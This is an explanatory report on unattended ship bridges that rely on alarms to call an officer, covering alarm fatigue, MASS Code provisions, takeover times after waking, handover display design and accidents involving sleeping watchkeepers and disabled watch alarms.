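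### How many alarms ships already have

The best counts of alarms come from Lloyd's Register, the British classification society, whose researchers recorded every one on the bridges of two modern passenger ships. *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry* (Schliemann-Haug, 2024) reports three recordings, all made in calm weather with good visibility.

| Passage | Time observed | Alarms on the bridge | Average per hour |
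| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minorca to Mallorca | 15 h 49 min | 352 | 22 |
| La Palma to Tenerife | 15 h 42 min | 105 | 7 |
| Through the Strait of Gibraltar at night | 2 h 41 min | 163 | 61 |

In the strait, alarms peaked at 74 an hour. The captain of another large cruise ship counted 2,748 navigation alarms in 14 days, or 196 a day.

These figures overstate how many alarms an officer on call would face. Alarms were most frequent near ports and in traffic lanes, where the bridge would have a full team, and many came from equipment unrelated to collisions. The ships on the first two passages were technically identical, but one had a third as many alarms as the other. The captain of the ship with fewer alarms had chosen more relaxed radar and chart settings than company policy prescribed. Easier harbour entrances and slightly lighter traffic also contributed, so the recordings do not show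 how much of the reduction came from the settings.

Unattended engine rooms are a closer comparison, because there too someone sleeps until an alarm sounds. In *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry*, a follow-up to an earlier paper with the same main title, Schliemann-Haug, Hemmingsen and Kloch (2025) analysed the alarm logs of five ships with engine rooms designed to run unattended. Alarms interrupted about 63% of the rest periods between ten at night and six in the morning.

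Individual ships differed widely from that average. An offshore vessel had no alarms on 70% of nights, one tanker had none on 62%, and another had none on only 6%. An engineer can evidently sleep undisturbed on most nights while the engine room is unattended, but approval of the arrangement does not guarantee this. Before a ship may run its engine room unattended, the crew demonstrates it during a sea trial of four to six hours, which is too short to show how the alarms will perform over a year.

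Bridge alarms would add to these. If bridge alarms used the same cabin panels and sounds on a ship like the noisier tanker, the half-asleep officer would also have to work out whether the alarm was about a pump or another ship.

### What crews do about it

Crews that get too many alarms adapt in ways that can make them miss important ones. Schliemann-Haug and colleagues asked each of 65 watchkeepers about the ten alarms they most typically encountered. Bridge officers said that about a quarter of these required action and that they read and quickly forgot roughly a third. Nearly 40% of them said that during a major fault or a demanding operation, they always or mostly had to accept alarms without time to read and understand them.

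Officers also underestimate how many alarms they receive. After the passage through the Strait of Gibraltar, they estimated 50 to 70 alarms, when there had been 163. They had navigated mainly by looking out of the windows and had more or less abandoned the alarm system. That was sensible on a crewed bridge, but an officer asleep in a cabin cannot do the same, because the alarm is the only source of information.

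Asked what value the frequent alerts for entering a marked area on the chart bring, one chief mate told Schliemann-Haug, "Honestly… it brings none." The cruise ship captain who counted 196 navigation alarms a day described a bridge where 12 displays sounded the same alarm slightly out of step, at more than 85 decibels, and the helmsman could not always hear orders. The captain wrote that taping over the buzzer used to be about the only way to reduce the noise.

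On some systems, an alarm that the crew silences but never acknowledges does not sound again when the same reading next crosses its limit. Too many alarms can therefore lead directly to missed ones. Lloyd's Register's *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue* (2025) describes a cruise ship's departure during which the watchkeeper silenced 34 of 42 observed alarms as repetitive, irrelevant or illogical. The log contained 106 alarms for the same period. Some of the alarms that were not observed had sounded at the same moment as others, and some had never sounded because of earlier silencing. For an empty bridge, a designer should make the alarm sound for each new dangerous encounter, whatever the officer did about the previous one.

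Schliemann-Haug and colleagues object to having a watchkeeper wait for an alarm, which they call a poor use of a human. They compare it to driving a car without windows and staying in lane by listening for lane-departure warnings. The comparison only partly fits an empty bridge, because software steers the ship and the officer does not have to navigate from one alarm to the next. It does apply when an alarm calls the officer, who by then has not seen the sea for hours.

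The surplus can be reduced, though. On the 11 ships whose engine-room logs the researchers analysed, the ten most frequent alarms made up about 39% of the total on average. On one cruise ship, a researcher and the crew spent a week on the ten worst alarms and fixed six, which had made up about 21% of all alarms over six months. The owner later dealt with the other four, which had made up another 27%. Most of the causes lay in the machinery. For instance, two valves in the steam plant were the wrong way round, so their controllers did the opposite of what the designers intended. Raising the alarm limit would have silenced the alarm without correcting this fault.

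If an officer gets repeated calls about ships that are passing safely, better tracking or an earlier turn by the software may fix the problem. Lowering the CPA limit should be the last resort.

### What the MASS Code requires of alerts

Chapter 13 of IMO's MASS Code covers alerts. It builds on bridge alert management, an IMO standard that ranks alerts by urgency and coordinates how bridge equipment presents them. *Development of a Concept for Bridge Alert Management* traces the standard to a group, coordinated by Germany, that drew on studies aboard working ships.

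Chapter 13 also recommends keeping alerts, especially urgent ones, to a minimum, with no more than one for each situation, where practicable. Each alert should give the operator enough information to understand the consequences and choose what to do. If several sound together, the operator must be able to judge which is most urgent.

One provision requires the crew to acknowledge a dangerous-target alarm at the station that handles collision avoidance. This suits an empty bridge well, because if that station is on the bridge, the officer cannot dismiss the alarm from bed. Under a neighbouring provision, the master should receive alerts at all times. If that means an audible alarm for each one, the alarms will wake the master as well as the officer on call. The Code allows alerts to appear silently at stations other than the one in charge, which may solve this problem.

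However, both passenger ships that Lloyd's Register observed complied with the bridge alert standard, and their officers were still overloaded. The standard distinguishes alarms from less urgent warnings, but none of the officers Schliemann-Haug interviewed made that distinction, even after hearing it explained.

The Code's other chapters deal with missed alarms to varying degrees.

| Failure | What the Code provides | What it leaves open |
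| --- | --- | --- |
| No sensor detects the object | The system continuously monitors "all information necessary for safe navigation" | The share of small craft it must detect, and at what distance |
| The position is false | Data should be accurate and sound, and designers should allow for events that affect several systems at once | Which independent source should check the satellite position |
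| The designers did not foresee the situation | The system should be able to detect whether it is within its design domain | How to test this for scenes that no list contains |
| The alarm path fails | Alerts for equipment failures and for loss of back-up equipment | Who or what monitors the navigation system itself |
| Too many alarms | One alert for each situation, and as few as possible | Any maximum number or rate of false calls |

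IMO has been stricter about the alarm path elsewhere in the same Code. The Code says that an independent function or a person should be able to supervise the ship's stability monitoring system and detect when it performs badly. It also says that if nobody acknowledges a fire alarm, a second alarm should sound automatically throughout the ship. The chapter on navigation has neither provision. Both would cost little and are at least as necessary on an empty bridge, so a flag state should ask for them when it approves one.

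According to MarineLink, the Lloyd's Register research found that no regulation required anyone to justify the safety benefit claimed for an alarm. The Code improves on this, because designers should now verify that the safety measures in their risk assessment work. An alarm that replaces a watch is such a measure, so its owner should have to show how often it fails.

To be 95% confident that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of the encounters that need a human, a tester needs about 300 such encounters in a row without a miss, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%. If one encounter in 100 needs a human, that means 30,000 encounters, which would take a ship with ten encounters a night more than eight years. Fifty ships with the same system could pool their records and reach that number in 60 nights, provided they kept the data for longer than the Code's minimum of 30 days. The records would still omit any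 boat that no sensor detected, so someone also has to stand on the bridge during the trials and write down what they see.

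## Taking control after an alarm

After an alarm, the officer called has to wake up or break off other work, reach the controls, find out why the alarm sounded, rebuild the traffic picture, decide what to do and do it. An officer relieving a colleague on a conventional bridge goes through most of the same steps, but with the colleague's help.

In the night passage, the officer could receive some of the information in bed. Hochgeschurz and colleagues describe a mobile device in B ZERO's design that tells the officer when and why the system needs help and can answer queries from anywhere on board. An officer who got a short message that the software had found no acceptable course, with a ship to starboard and 32 minutes to go, could start thinking about the problem on the way to the bridge.

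On the bridge, the officer first needs to know whether the software is still steering and what it will do next. Traffic, weather or an equipment fault may have caused the alarm. If the cause is an equipment fault, the officer has to work out which displays are still reliable before using them to judge the traffic.

Understanding the traffic probably takes longest. A glance at the radar shows where the other ships are, but not how they have been moving. The westbound ship's bearing changes so slowly that an officer taking compass bearings would need several minutes to confirm what the software has already calculated.

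The officer has options that the software lacked, including accepting the pass at 0.7 miles, asking the westbound ship's crew by radio what they intend, sounding the whistle and waking the master. Whatever the choice, the officer then has to stay and check that both ships do what they are supposed to.

The officer may also leave the software in control, but that decision takes as much understanding as taking over. Someone who cannot see why the ship is turning may cancel a good manoeuvre. Pressure from the company could instead discourage an officer from intervening. Aarset (2026), in *Will captains hesitate to intervene in autonomous ferry operations?*, presents a question raised by Asbjørn Lein Aalberg and Ole Andreas Alsos, two researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), about whether operators who are penalised for taking control would delay doing so when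 safety requires it. A shipowner who counts every takeover as a failure runs the same risk when the bridge is unattended until an alarm calls the officer.

### What 47 masters reported

The closest evidence from real ships comes from a survey by Gdynia Maritime University in Poland, published in 2025 as *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues reasoned that an ordinary ship is autonomous from the master's point of view, because it runs without the master until an officer calls. Forty-seven masters, all men, answered their online questionnaire. Of these, 38 had received emergency calls to the bridge, on average about 11 in a career.

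The masters estimated that they needed an average of 2.9 minutes in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes for a routine call, to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to decide. The longest answers were 10 minutes for an emergency and 30 for a routine call. Nine masters gave five minutes for an emergency. A ship at 18 knots covers 1.5 nautical miles in that time. More experienced masters did not report shorter times.

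The questionnaire then asked about two particular emergencies, the master's latest and the most stressful.

| | Latest call | Most stressful call |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time to understand the situation and take over | 3.2 minutes | 3.1 minutes |
| Average time available | 10.3 minutes | 8.1 minutes |
| Handover by the officer of the watch | Effective in 32 cases, partly effective in 5 | Effective in 27 cases, partly effective in 9, ineffective in 1 |
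| Bridge alarms | No help in 9 cases | Effective in 18 cases, partly effective in 8, ineffective in 11 |

On average, then, the masters had five minutes to spare in the most stressful cases. The averages do not show how many ran out of time. A master who needed 10 minutes would have arrived too late for a typical call of this kind.

The response took about three minutes whether or not the situation was urgent. Wróbel and colleagues suggest that explaining the urgency would take too long, so masters hurry every time and judge how urgent the situation is when they arrive. An officer who has answered many needless alarms may not keep hurrying.

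In the most stressful cases, alarms were ineffective 11 times and the officer's handover only once. This matters for an empty bridge, where the called officer can at first rely only on the automation. Present alarms are therefore a poor substitute for a colleague. However, the alarms in these cases came from ordinary bridge equipment that was not designed to brief a newcomer, and a display built for that purpose might do better.

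Collision threats were the most common reason for an emergency call, at 44%, followed by technical faults (25%), heavy traffic (21%) and bad weather (14%). Masters also named collision avoidance most often as the most stressful situation, although they must have dealt with it many times. Wróbel and colleagues suspect that officers had called the masters too late. Software has an advantage here because it can call at a fixed limit, while an officer may hesitate to wake the master.

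No master mentioned fire when asked about the usual reasons for a call, but some named it as their most stressful experience. So designers who ask experts for a list of triggers, as the B ZERO team did, may miss rare dangers that those experts have lived through.

The survey has serious limits. The masters answered from memory, and only 37 completed every question, a sample that Wróbel and colleagues concede is hardly representative. The paper is also inconsistent about the walk to the bridge. The survey question included it, but Wróbel and colleagues discuss the answers as if they left it out. If they did, the real times are longer. The paper gives no separate figures for masters who were asleep.

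Most importantly, each call came from a person who could keep looking after the ship while the master caught up. Three minutes is therefore optimistic for an officer who arrives alone on an empty bridge.

### Grogginess and night vision

Sleep inertia is the grogginess people feel after waking. In a 1999 experiment that resembles a night call, Bruck and Pisani woke 12 people with a fire alarm and had them direct a simulated firefighting operation. Their decision-making scores were as low as 51% of normal in the first three minutes and still as low as 80% after half an hour. For the first nine minutes, people woken from deep sleep did worse than people woken from dreaming sleep.

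In a 2006 experiment, Wertz and colleagues found that people did worse at simple addition just after waking from a full night's sleep than they did later, after a night without sleep. The worst effects passed within about ten minutes, but slight effects lasted for up to two hours.

An officer who reaches the controls three minutes after waking, the Gdynia figure, would be in time to act but would be making decisions while performance is near its lowest. SINTEF's allowance of 20 minutes for a sleeping person therefore looks more realistic than its earlier figure of 10, though some impairment may remain even after that long. The percentages may not apply exactly on a ship, because climbing stairs and sensing danger could wake a person faster than sitting at a computer in a laboratory.

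Night vision also takes up to half an hour to return fully after bright light, so an officer who switches on the cabin lamp and climbs a lit stairway will at first see little through the bridge windows. Bright screens on the bridge can make this worse. Ocean Autonomy's *When technology takes the night watch* describes a new passenger ferry whose crew covered the displays with paper and posters because they were too bright for night use. Dim red lighting in the cabin and on the stairs would be a cheap improvement.

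If the software can keep the ship safe for ten more minutes, the officer should use that time to look and listen before changing anything. A ship whose software cannot do this needs someone who is already awake when the alarm sounds.

B ZERO's scheduled handover includes a check that the officer is fit to take over. On a conventional bridge the departing officer judges this in person, and Hochgeschurz and colleagues had not yet decided how a machine should do it. Under their list for an unexpected call, the officer only has to confirm his or her identity, so the fitness check is missing when the officer is most likely to have just woken up. A simple test would be to have the officer point out on the display the ship that caused the alarm. It takes seconds, and a wrong answer would be a reason to wake the master.

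### Takeover experiments

B ZERO provides little evidence about how officers take control after an alarm. The team planned to observe officers taking over the watch in a simulator and on the test ship, but the pandemic prevented both, so it relied on online interviews and workshops. Hochgeschurz and colleagues leave open whether the system will hand over the watch as well as an officer does.

*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024), a Norwegian study of remote supervision, measured takeovers by 32 people, including navigators and video gamers. Each participant watched one or three vessels in a simulated operation for five or 30 minutes, then had 20 or 60 seconds to intervene, with or without a decision-support system. In the first event, the automation detected the problem and handed over control. In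 the second, the participant had to notice the problem and take control unprompted.

Performance fell when people had three vessels to watch, only 20 seconds to act, or no decision support. Half an hour of watching affected boredom but did little harm to performance. Neither navigators nor gamers performed better than the other.

Cheng, Veitch and colleagues (2024) appear to have analysed the same experiment in *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations*, so their results are not independent confirmation. The experiment used a virtual version of the research ferry milliAmpere2. They built a statistical model of how each condition changed the probability of an error. Available time had the largest effect, followed by the complexity of the task and whether the operator received a warning. Boredom had an effect only in combination with available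 time.

That last result is based on little data. The experiment had 32 participants and 32 possible combinations of conditions, since each of the five conditions had two settings. An experiment of this size can estimate the effect of each condition much better than the interaction between two of them.

The participants were awake, at the controls and already watching, so a window of 20 or 60 seconds can't be applied directly to an officer in a cabin. The gamers' success is also little evidence about larger ships, because steering a small ferry clear of an obstacle takes less knowledge of COLREG than a crossing among fishing boats. The amount of time available should still matter, since an officer who starts with no picture of the traffic has even more to do in it.

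A British simulator study shows that an alarm does not always lead people to the fault. In *An Analytical Assessment of the Situational Awareness of Seafarers*, Chan, Pazouki and Norman put 36 cadets and 14 qualified officers on watch on a simulated bulk carrier, with paperwork to do. In one exercise the rudder stuck to one side. In another the gyrocompass, which gives the autopilot its heading, drifted by three degrees a minute, so the ship slowly turned while the heading display still showed the planned course. In both, an alarm sounded when the ship was about 20 degrees off course.

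| Fault | Reacted before the alarm | Reacted after the alarm | Never reacted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rudder | 26 people | 19 | 5 |
| Gyrocompass | 8 people | 7 | 35 |

With the rudder fault, the alarm prompted most of those who had not yet noticed the problem to react. With the gyrocompass fault, 42 people had not reacted when the alarm sounded, and 35 of them still did nothing in the remaining four minutes. These 35 included half of the qualified officers. They could have detected the fault from the clicking of the magnetic compass, the clouds moving past the windows, or a second gyrocompass, which would have shown the true heading.

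The most likely explanation is that the radar confirmed the first fault, while the main displays contradicted the alarm for the second. Chan and colleagues suggest that people trusted the automation more than their own abilities. An officer who has just reached an empty bridge has even less reason to doubt a display that looks normal, so the system should show which two sources disagree.

None of these experiments involved waking the participants. Owners who hold unannounced night drills to time their officers could partly fill this gap by also showing them a simulated encounter on the bridge displays and scoring their decisions, while another officer controls the real ship.

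### What carries over from cars

Researchers have measured takeovers far more often in cars than on ships. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review, gives an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with the averages of individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Those figures do not apply to ships, because a car driver is already in the seat with the road in view.

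The driver's task also differs from the officer's. According to *Getting the driver back into the loop*, earlier research found that drivers in simple traffic could steady the car within a few seconds of a handover, but that tactical decisions benefited from more time. An autopilot already holds a ship steady, so an officer called by an alarm mostly has to make the slower, tactical decisions.

The factors that speed up a response are more likely to transfer to ships. *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, by Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, cites an analysis of 129 studies that found drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent, when they were not holding a device, and when the alert combined a visual signal with sound or vibration. A cabin alarm could combine a lamp with a vibrating pad under the mattress.

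They also cite evidence that drivers took at least 15 seconds to resume their normal pattern of watching the road. Touching the controls is therefore a poor measure of readiness, which supports SINTEF's choice to include situational awareness in the response time.

Bazilinskyy and colleagues had eight Dutch driving assessors sit behind a dummy steering wheel in the back of a car that a hidden professional drove. They told the assessors that they did not have to watch the road while the supposed automation was active, but the assessors generally stayed attentive. Results from volunteers who keep watching will make takeovers look easier than they are for an officer who is in bed and cannot see the sea.

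### The ironies of automation

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described several "ironies of automation". Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they cannot automate. These are often the hardest tasks, and they arise when something has gone wrong. The person who takes over needs more skill than before but has had less practice, because the machine does the routine work. Designers also ask people to monitor a machine that seldom fails, which people do badly.

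In *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, Porathe (2023) expects shore operators to face several of these problems, losing their skills and "ship sense" if a mature system rarely needs them. An officer who still stands some watches is in a different position, so the ironies apply unevenly.

Leaving the bridge empty mostly removes the problem of monitoring. Hochgeschurz and colleagues count this as an advantage over supervision because boredom and fatigue are less likely. But the irony of the leftover task still applies, because the officer gets only the encounters that the software cannot solve. Having stood a watch the previous afternoon does not make those encounters easier.

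It is doubtful whether officers would lose their skills. If three officers share the day equally and the bridge is empty for eight hours, each officer's time on watch falls from eight hours to five hours 20 minutes. Under B ZERO's scheme, the crew would still navigate in shallow water and in areas with shore-based traffic control, where there is most to practise, so officers would lose mainly quiet hours on the open sea. Hochgeschurz and colleagues hope that these scheduled takeovers will help to preserve skills.

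That reasoning holds for an experienced officer on a ship that often comes near land. It is weaker for a newly qualified officer, who learns what a normal crossing looks like by watching hundreds of them, many in open water. It is also weaker on a long ocean passage, where weeks may go by without a busy watch.

Officers can also spend hours on the bridge without getting practice at handling encounters, because if the software keeps choosing the turns, they practise only supervision. In Chan and colleagues' gyrocompass exercise, people on watch overlooked a fault in equipment they trusted, which suggests that ordinary automation already has a similar effect. Owners should therefore set aside watches on which officers resolve encounters themselves and the software only warns them.

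Normal watches give officers no practice in understanding an encounter that is already half over. A conventional officer of the watch seldom needs this skill, so existing certificates are weak evidence that an officer has it. Officers can practise it in a simulator by starting in the middle of a scenario with no briefing.

Porathe doubts that operators who have lost their manual skills could steer a ship entirely by hand. He suggests letting them set a heading and speed, or drag points on the planned route. A groggy officer on board might also make fewer mistakes that way, but hand steering has to remain possible there because the alarm may mean that the autopilot has failed.

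### What the handover display should show

No colleague is there to brief the officer who takes over after an alarm, so a handover display has to give that briefing. Hochgeschurz and colleagues list what B ZERO's display should provide, and Porathe has sketched a screen for shore operators that he calls a "quickly getting into the loop display". The two proposals largely agree.

| What the officer needs to know | What the display offers | Proposed by |
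| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is in control | Whether the software is steering and whether it is within its limits | Hochgeschurz and colleagues |
| Why the alarm sounded | A symbol for the type of encounter, with a short explanation | Porathe |
| How much time is left | A countdown to the software's own manoeuvre | Porathe |
| Which ship matters | Its position, distance, CPA, TCPA and AIS identity | Hochgeschurz and colleagues |
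| Which rule applies | The relevant part of COLREG, including whether the rules for restricted visibility apply | Both |
| Where the ship can go | Nearby hazards and the room left for manoeuvre | Hochgeschurz and colleagues |
| What to do | One or more manoeuvres that the officer can accept or override | Both |

B ZERO's plan and Porathe differ over when the officer should take control after an unexpected call. Under the plan, the officer takes the watch early, whereas Porathe insists that the automation should never "give up" and hand the ship to an unprepared operator.

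Porathe's order is safer as long as the software works. The officer must be able to override the software immediately in any case, so formally taking the watch early saves little time and puts the ship in the hands of someone who does not yet know where the danger is. If the software itself has failed, the officer has to take over at once and work out the situation afterwards.

The countdown matters because automation can take drastic action the crew did not expect. Porathe gives the example of the cruise ship Viking Sky, which lost all propulsion in a storm off Norway in March 2019 with 1,373 people on board. The safety system had automatically shut down the diesel generators because of low oil readings, and the ship drifted to within about a ship's length of grounding. Porathe, drawing on an interim accident report, argues that the crew should have been able to postpone the shutdown, even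 at the risk of damaging the engines. A handover display should likewise show any pending automatic action and let the crew delay it.

Some evidence suggests that such displays help. The dissertation *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* tested displays that show the reasoning of a collision-avoidance system. The displays affected situational awareness and task performance but not mental workload. In the experiment by Veitch and colleagues, people without decision support did worse. Both results concern people supervising a system. They make it plausible that a display would help a newly woken officer, but they don't show how many minutes it would save.

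More information does not always help an officer taking control. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* covers research in which unsafe human actions are concentrated in handovers and emergencies, when people have least time to read. The review proposes a display that estimates the operator's condition and adjusts how much it explains. A simpler version could show a newly woken officer one screen with the dangerous ship, the time left and the proposed manoeuvre, and show the rest at the press of a button.

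The main weakness of any such display is that it depends on the software interpreting the situation correctly, which Porathe acknowledges it will not always do. If the software identifies two fishing boats as one, the alarm, the chart and the recommended turn will all contain the same mistake, and a tidy explanation will make it more convincing. The officer therefore needs information the software has not interpreted, such as the raw radar picture and the view from the windows. For operators ashore, *Foundation models on the bridge* cites a prototype control centre that puts the camera view first and clearly marks who has control.

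The display should also show which manoeuvres the software rejected, and why. In the night passage, the officer would see that the software rejected the turn to starboard because of the fishing boats, and that holding course would mean passing at 0.7 miles. Knowing the software was applying a one-mile limit, the officer could decide in seconds whether a slightly closer pass is acceptable.

An owner can test whether people can use the display. NTNU researchers want measurable requirements in place of claims that a system is intuitive. Ocean Autonomy gives the example that 95% of qualified navigators should be able to activate a function within 30 seconds after an hour's training. For an empty bridge, the equivalent would be that 95% of officers, woken without notice, can name the dangerous ship and the reason for the call within a set time. The owner would still have to plan for the 5% who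 might not manage this in time.

### One operator and several ships

When an alarm sounds ashore, the operator may be dealing with another ship. Porathe asks whether that operator would need six seconds or six minutes to understand the situation, and thinks minutes are more likely.

He proposes defining readiness levels, much like SINTEF's degrees of human availability, and having the automation adapt its behaviour to the current level. Operators would alternate between quiet periods with up to six ships on the open ocean and demanding periods with a single ship entering port. The idea would also work on board. An officer could register as asleep, awake in the office or on the bridge, and the system would call earlier or later accordingly.

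There is little evidence for any particular number of ships. Veitch and colleagues found that participants performed worse with three vessels than with one, but did not test six. *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, a student thesis, compared groups monitoring one, three and six vessels. It had 13 participants across the three groups, too few to settle the question.

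Simple arithmetic shows how often calls would collide. Suppose each ship calls at random about once a day and each call occupies the operator for half an hour. When one of six ships calls, the chance that the operator is already busy with one of the other five is roughly

5 × 0.5 / 24 ≈ 10%

With about six calls a day, a ship has to wait more than 200 times a year. If calls took only ten minutes, the chance of having to wait would fall to about 3.5%.

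Having operators share a group of ships helps more than hiring more operators. If two operators share 12 ships, each still has six on average, but the chance that both are busy when a call comes is only about 2%. The operator who is free may know nothing about the ship that calls, though when operators are called only by alarm, the usual operator may not know much more.

This calculation assumes that calls are independent, but fog or satellite jamming can affect several ships in the same sea at once, and a software fault can affect a whole fleet on the same night. The centre would then face many calls when each is hardest to resolve. It needs enough staff to handle them all at once, or the ships need fallbacks that can last until somebody is free.

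An operator responsible for several ships can also give a command to the wrong one, an error that cannot happen on a ship's own bridge. Cheng and colleagues include it among the mistakes they collected from earlier research. An operator who has just spent half an hour steering one ship clear of traffic may still have its surroundings in mind when another ship's alarm sounds. The control desk should therefore block commands to every ship except the one the operator has selected, and keep that ship's name and camera view in sight while the operator has control.

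## Whether an empty bridge would make ships safer

An officer called by alarm starts with less information than one who has been on watch, so an empty bridge can make ships safer only if it has a larger benefit elsewhere. Supporters expect that benefit to come from sleep. They argue that tired and bored watchkeepers cause accidents, and that fewer night watches would leave officers rested. They also argue that engine rooms have relied on alarms in this way for decades, and that the system will catch what an alert officer would have caught. The argument fails if officers don't get the extra sleep, or if the system misses more than tired officers do.

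### Accidents with a sleeping or inattentive officer

Officers sometimes fall asleep on watch. According to the shipping news site gCaptain, the British Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) reported in 2004 that a third of the incidents it had investigated over ten years involved a tired watchkeeper alone on the bridge at night. In a closed vote among Swedish officers in 2003, 73% admitted they had fallen asleep on watch at least once. Neither figure measures the risk per watch, because investigators pick the serious cases and the vote covered whole careers.

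In October 2024, a cargo ship nearly ran aground in Danish waters after its chief officer fell asleep on watch. Malta's Marine Safety Investigation Unit (2025) reports in *MV Kairit Near-grounding in Danish territorial waters* that the officer had been up since about seven the previous morning, had rested for two hours at most, and took the watch from midnight to seven. Soon after five, a shore station called because the ship had missed a turn, and the station's operator thought the officer sounded tired. At about 0540 the officer sent the lookout on a safety round, sat down and fell asleep with the watch alarm off. Radio calls, radio alarms and a ringing phone did not wake the officer. The ship was 1.5 miles off course and heading for the Danish coast when the master came up at 0650 to take over the watch.

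Two ships ran aground with their watch alarms off. In May 2025 the container ship *NCL Salten* failed to turn in a Norwegian fjord and ended up on the lawn of a house. The second officer admitted to falling asleep, and inspectors confirmed that the alarm was off, according to The Maritime Executive's *Norway Confirms Bridge Alarms Were Turned Off Before Boxship Grounded* (2025). *BBC Marmara* hit a Scottish island at 0332 one night in July 2021, when its watchkeeper had been drinking. MAIB's *Grounding of general cargo vessel BBC Marmara* (2023) also attributes the grounding to the absence of a lookout, the disabled watch alarm and a distracted traffic operator ashore.

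*Solong*'s collision with *Stena Immaculate* fits the argument less well. On the morning of 10 March 2025, the container ship *Solong* hit the anchored tanker off the Humber at 16 knots, killing an able seaman, Mark Angelo Pernia. The master, Vladimir Motin, had taken over as the lone watchkeeper at 0700, according to MAIB's interim report (2025). The tanker had been visible on *Solong*'s systems for more than 30 minutes and to the naked eye for 12, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *North Sea boat crash captain convicted over ‘exceptionally bad’ negligence* (2026).

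Nobody has established that Motin was asleep. He told the court that he had not slept or left the bridge, and that he had pressed the wrong button when he tried to switch off the autopilot (The Maritime Executive, *Captain of Solong Gets Six Years as Court Cites “Complacency and Arrogance”*, 2026). In *R v Vladimir Motin*, the judge, Baker (2026), concluded that Motin had failed to identify the risk of collision and sentenced him to six years for gross negligence manslaughter. The case is therefore evidence that a lone officer can overlook an obvious danger in daylight, but not that fatigue was the reason.

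An anchored tanker is about the easiest thing for software to detect, because it is large and does not move. Under B ZERO's limit of 12 minutes, an alarm would have sounded when *Solong* was still 3.2 miles away. But the prosecutors noted that *Solong*'s radar alerts were working, and they reached only the man who was not reacting. Nothing alerted anyone else, and a ship can have an alarm that does so while keeping an officer on the bridge.

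All four accidents also happened where ABB's B0 conditions, which require deep water and 10 clear miles in every direction, would have kept an officer on watch. An empty bridge could have helped only indirectly, by giving the officer more sleep earlier in the voyage. That was not possible on *Kairit*, because it had left port at ten the evening before and was in shallow Baltic waters all night.

### How the watch alarm works, and how it fails

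The watch alarm is the nearest thing ships already have to an automatic call. It runs on a timer that the officer resets with a single action, such as pressing a button. IMO's *Performance Standards for a Bridge Navigational Watch Alarm System (BNWAS)* (2002) sets out what follows if the officer does not:

| Time since the last reset | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 3 to 12 minutes, as the master has set it | A light flashes on the bridge |
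| 15 seconds later | An alarm sounds on the bridge |
| Another 15 seconds later | An alarm sounds where the master or a back-up officer is |
| Another 90 seconds later, or up to 3 minutes on larger ships | An alarm calls other crew members who can act |

The alarms outside the bridge must be loud enough to wake people, and the crew can cancel them only from the bridge. Even on the longest setting, the alarm would have called *Kairit*'s master at about six o'clock, some 50 minutes before he happened to come to the bridge. But a faster ship, travelling at 16 knots, covers 3.3 miles in the 12.5 minutes before its master hears the alarm, which may be too far in a fjord.

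The most common failure is that someone has switched the alarm off. IMO's standard requires equipment that the crew cannot tamper with, but also an "off" setting that only the master should be able to select. Motin routinely sailed without the alarm. *BBC Marmara*'s crew thought it "an inconvenient distraction" and often disabled it, according to The Maritime Executive's *UK MAIB Watch Officer Was Sleeping and Likely Drunk*. They also logged a lookout who was not present.

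A watch alarm that is switched on can still fail to detect that nobody is keeping watch. In 2023 a deckhand fell asleep at the helm of *Cindy B*, an American towing vessel, and the barge it was pushing struck a dock. NTSB's *Deckhand Asleep at Helm Led to Dock Contact* (2024) attributes the alerter's silence to a swinging radio microphone, presumably because the alerter registered the movement as a person's. An officer who is awake but not looking can reset the timer just as easily by pressing the button. Baker declined to find that a working watch alarm would have prevented the *Solong* collision.

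These failures are relevant to an empty bridge because the people disturbed by the alarm would again be in charge of it. Crews must respond to a watch alarm every few minutes even when nothing is wrong. They will have less reason to disable a traffic alarm, which sounds only when a ship comes too close, provided it doesn't sound needlessly several times a week. Disabling it would be more dangerous, though, because nobody would be on the bridge to keep a lookout, whereas most officers are still awake and looking out when a watch alarm is off.

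Designers can remove much of this risk by requiring a working alarm before the crew can leave the bridge. The software should not take over the watch until someone in the cabin has answered a test call, and it should call the master if anyone later switches off the alarm. After *BBC Marmara*, the system should also record who was where, rather than leaving this to a logbook that the crew fills in.

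### Whether officers would be better rested

Project Horizon, a European study that reported in 2012, put watchkeepers through simulated voyages at Warsash in England and Gothenburg in Sweden. It mainly compared two common patterns, six hours on and six off, and four on and eight off. InterManager's *Six hours on six hours off watch roster is ‘most tiring’* (2012) reports that participants in all four watchkeeping groups sometimes fell fully asleep on duty, and that the six-hour pattern was the most tiring. REF's *Project HORIZON*, a summary for a British research assessment, reports that 20% of watchkeepers at Warsash fell asleep during watches from midnight to six, and that reaction times worsened over the watch and the week.

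The Martha project followed from 2013 to 2016. *Alert*, the page where the Dutch maritime research institute MARIN presents its own project on empty bridges, describes both projects as attempts to change watch schedules without reducing total hours. MARIN judges that the new schedules did not significantly improve conditions on board. It makes this judgment in a single sentence, without figures, to explain why something more radical is necessary.

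Horizon supports the idea that removing night watches would help, because it found that sleepiness was concentrated in those watches. But it compared ways of dividing up a full day of watches, so it did not measure officers who stand fewer. Those officers would also be sleeping on call. Lloyd's Register analysed logs from ships with unattended engine rooms and found that alarms interrupted about 63% of night-time rest periods. If bridge alarms wake officers as often, removing night watches may still leave them tired.

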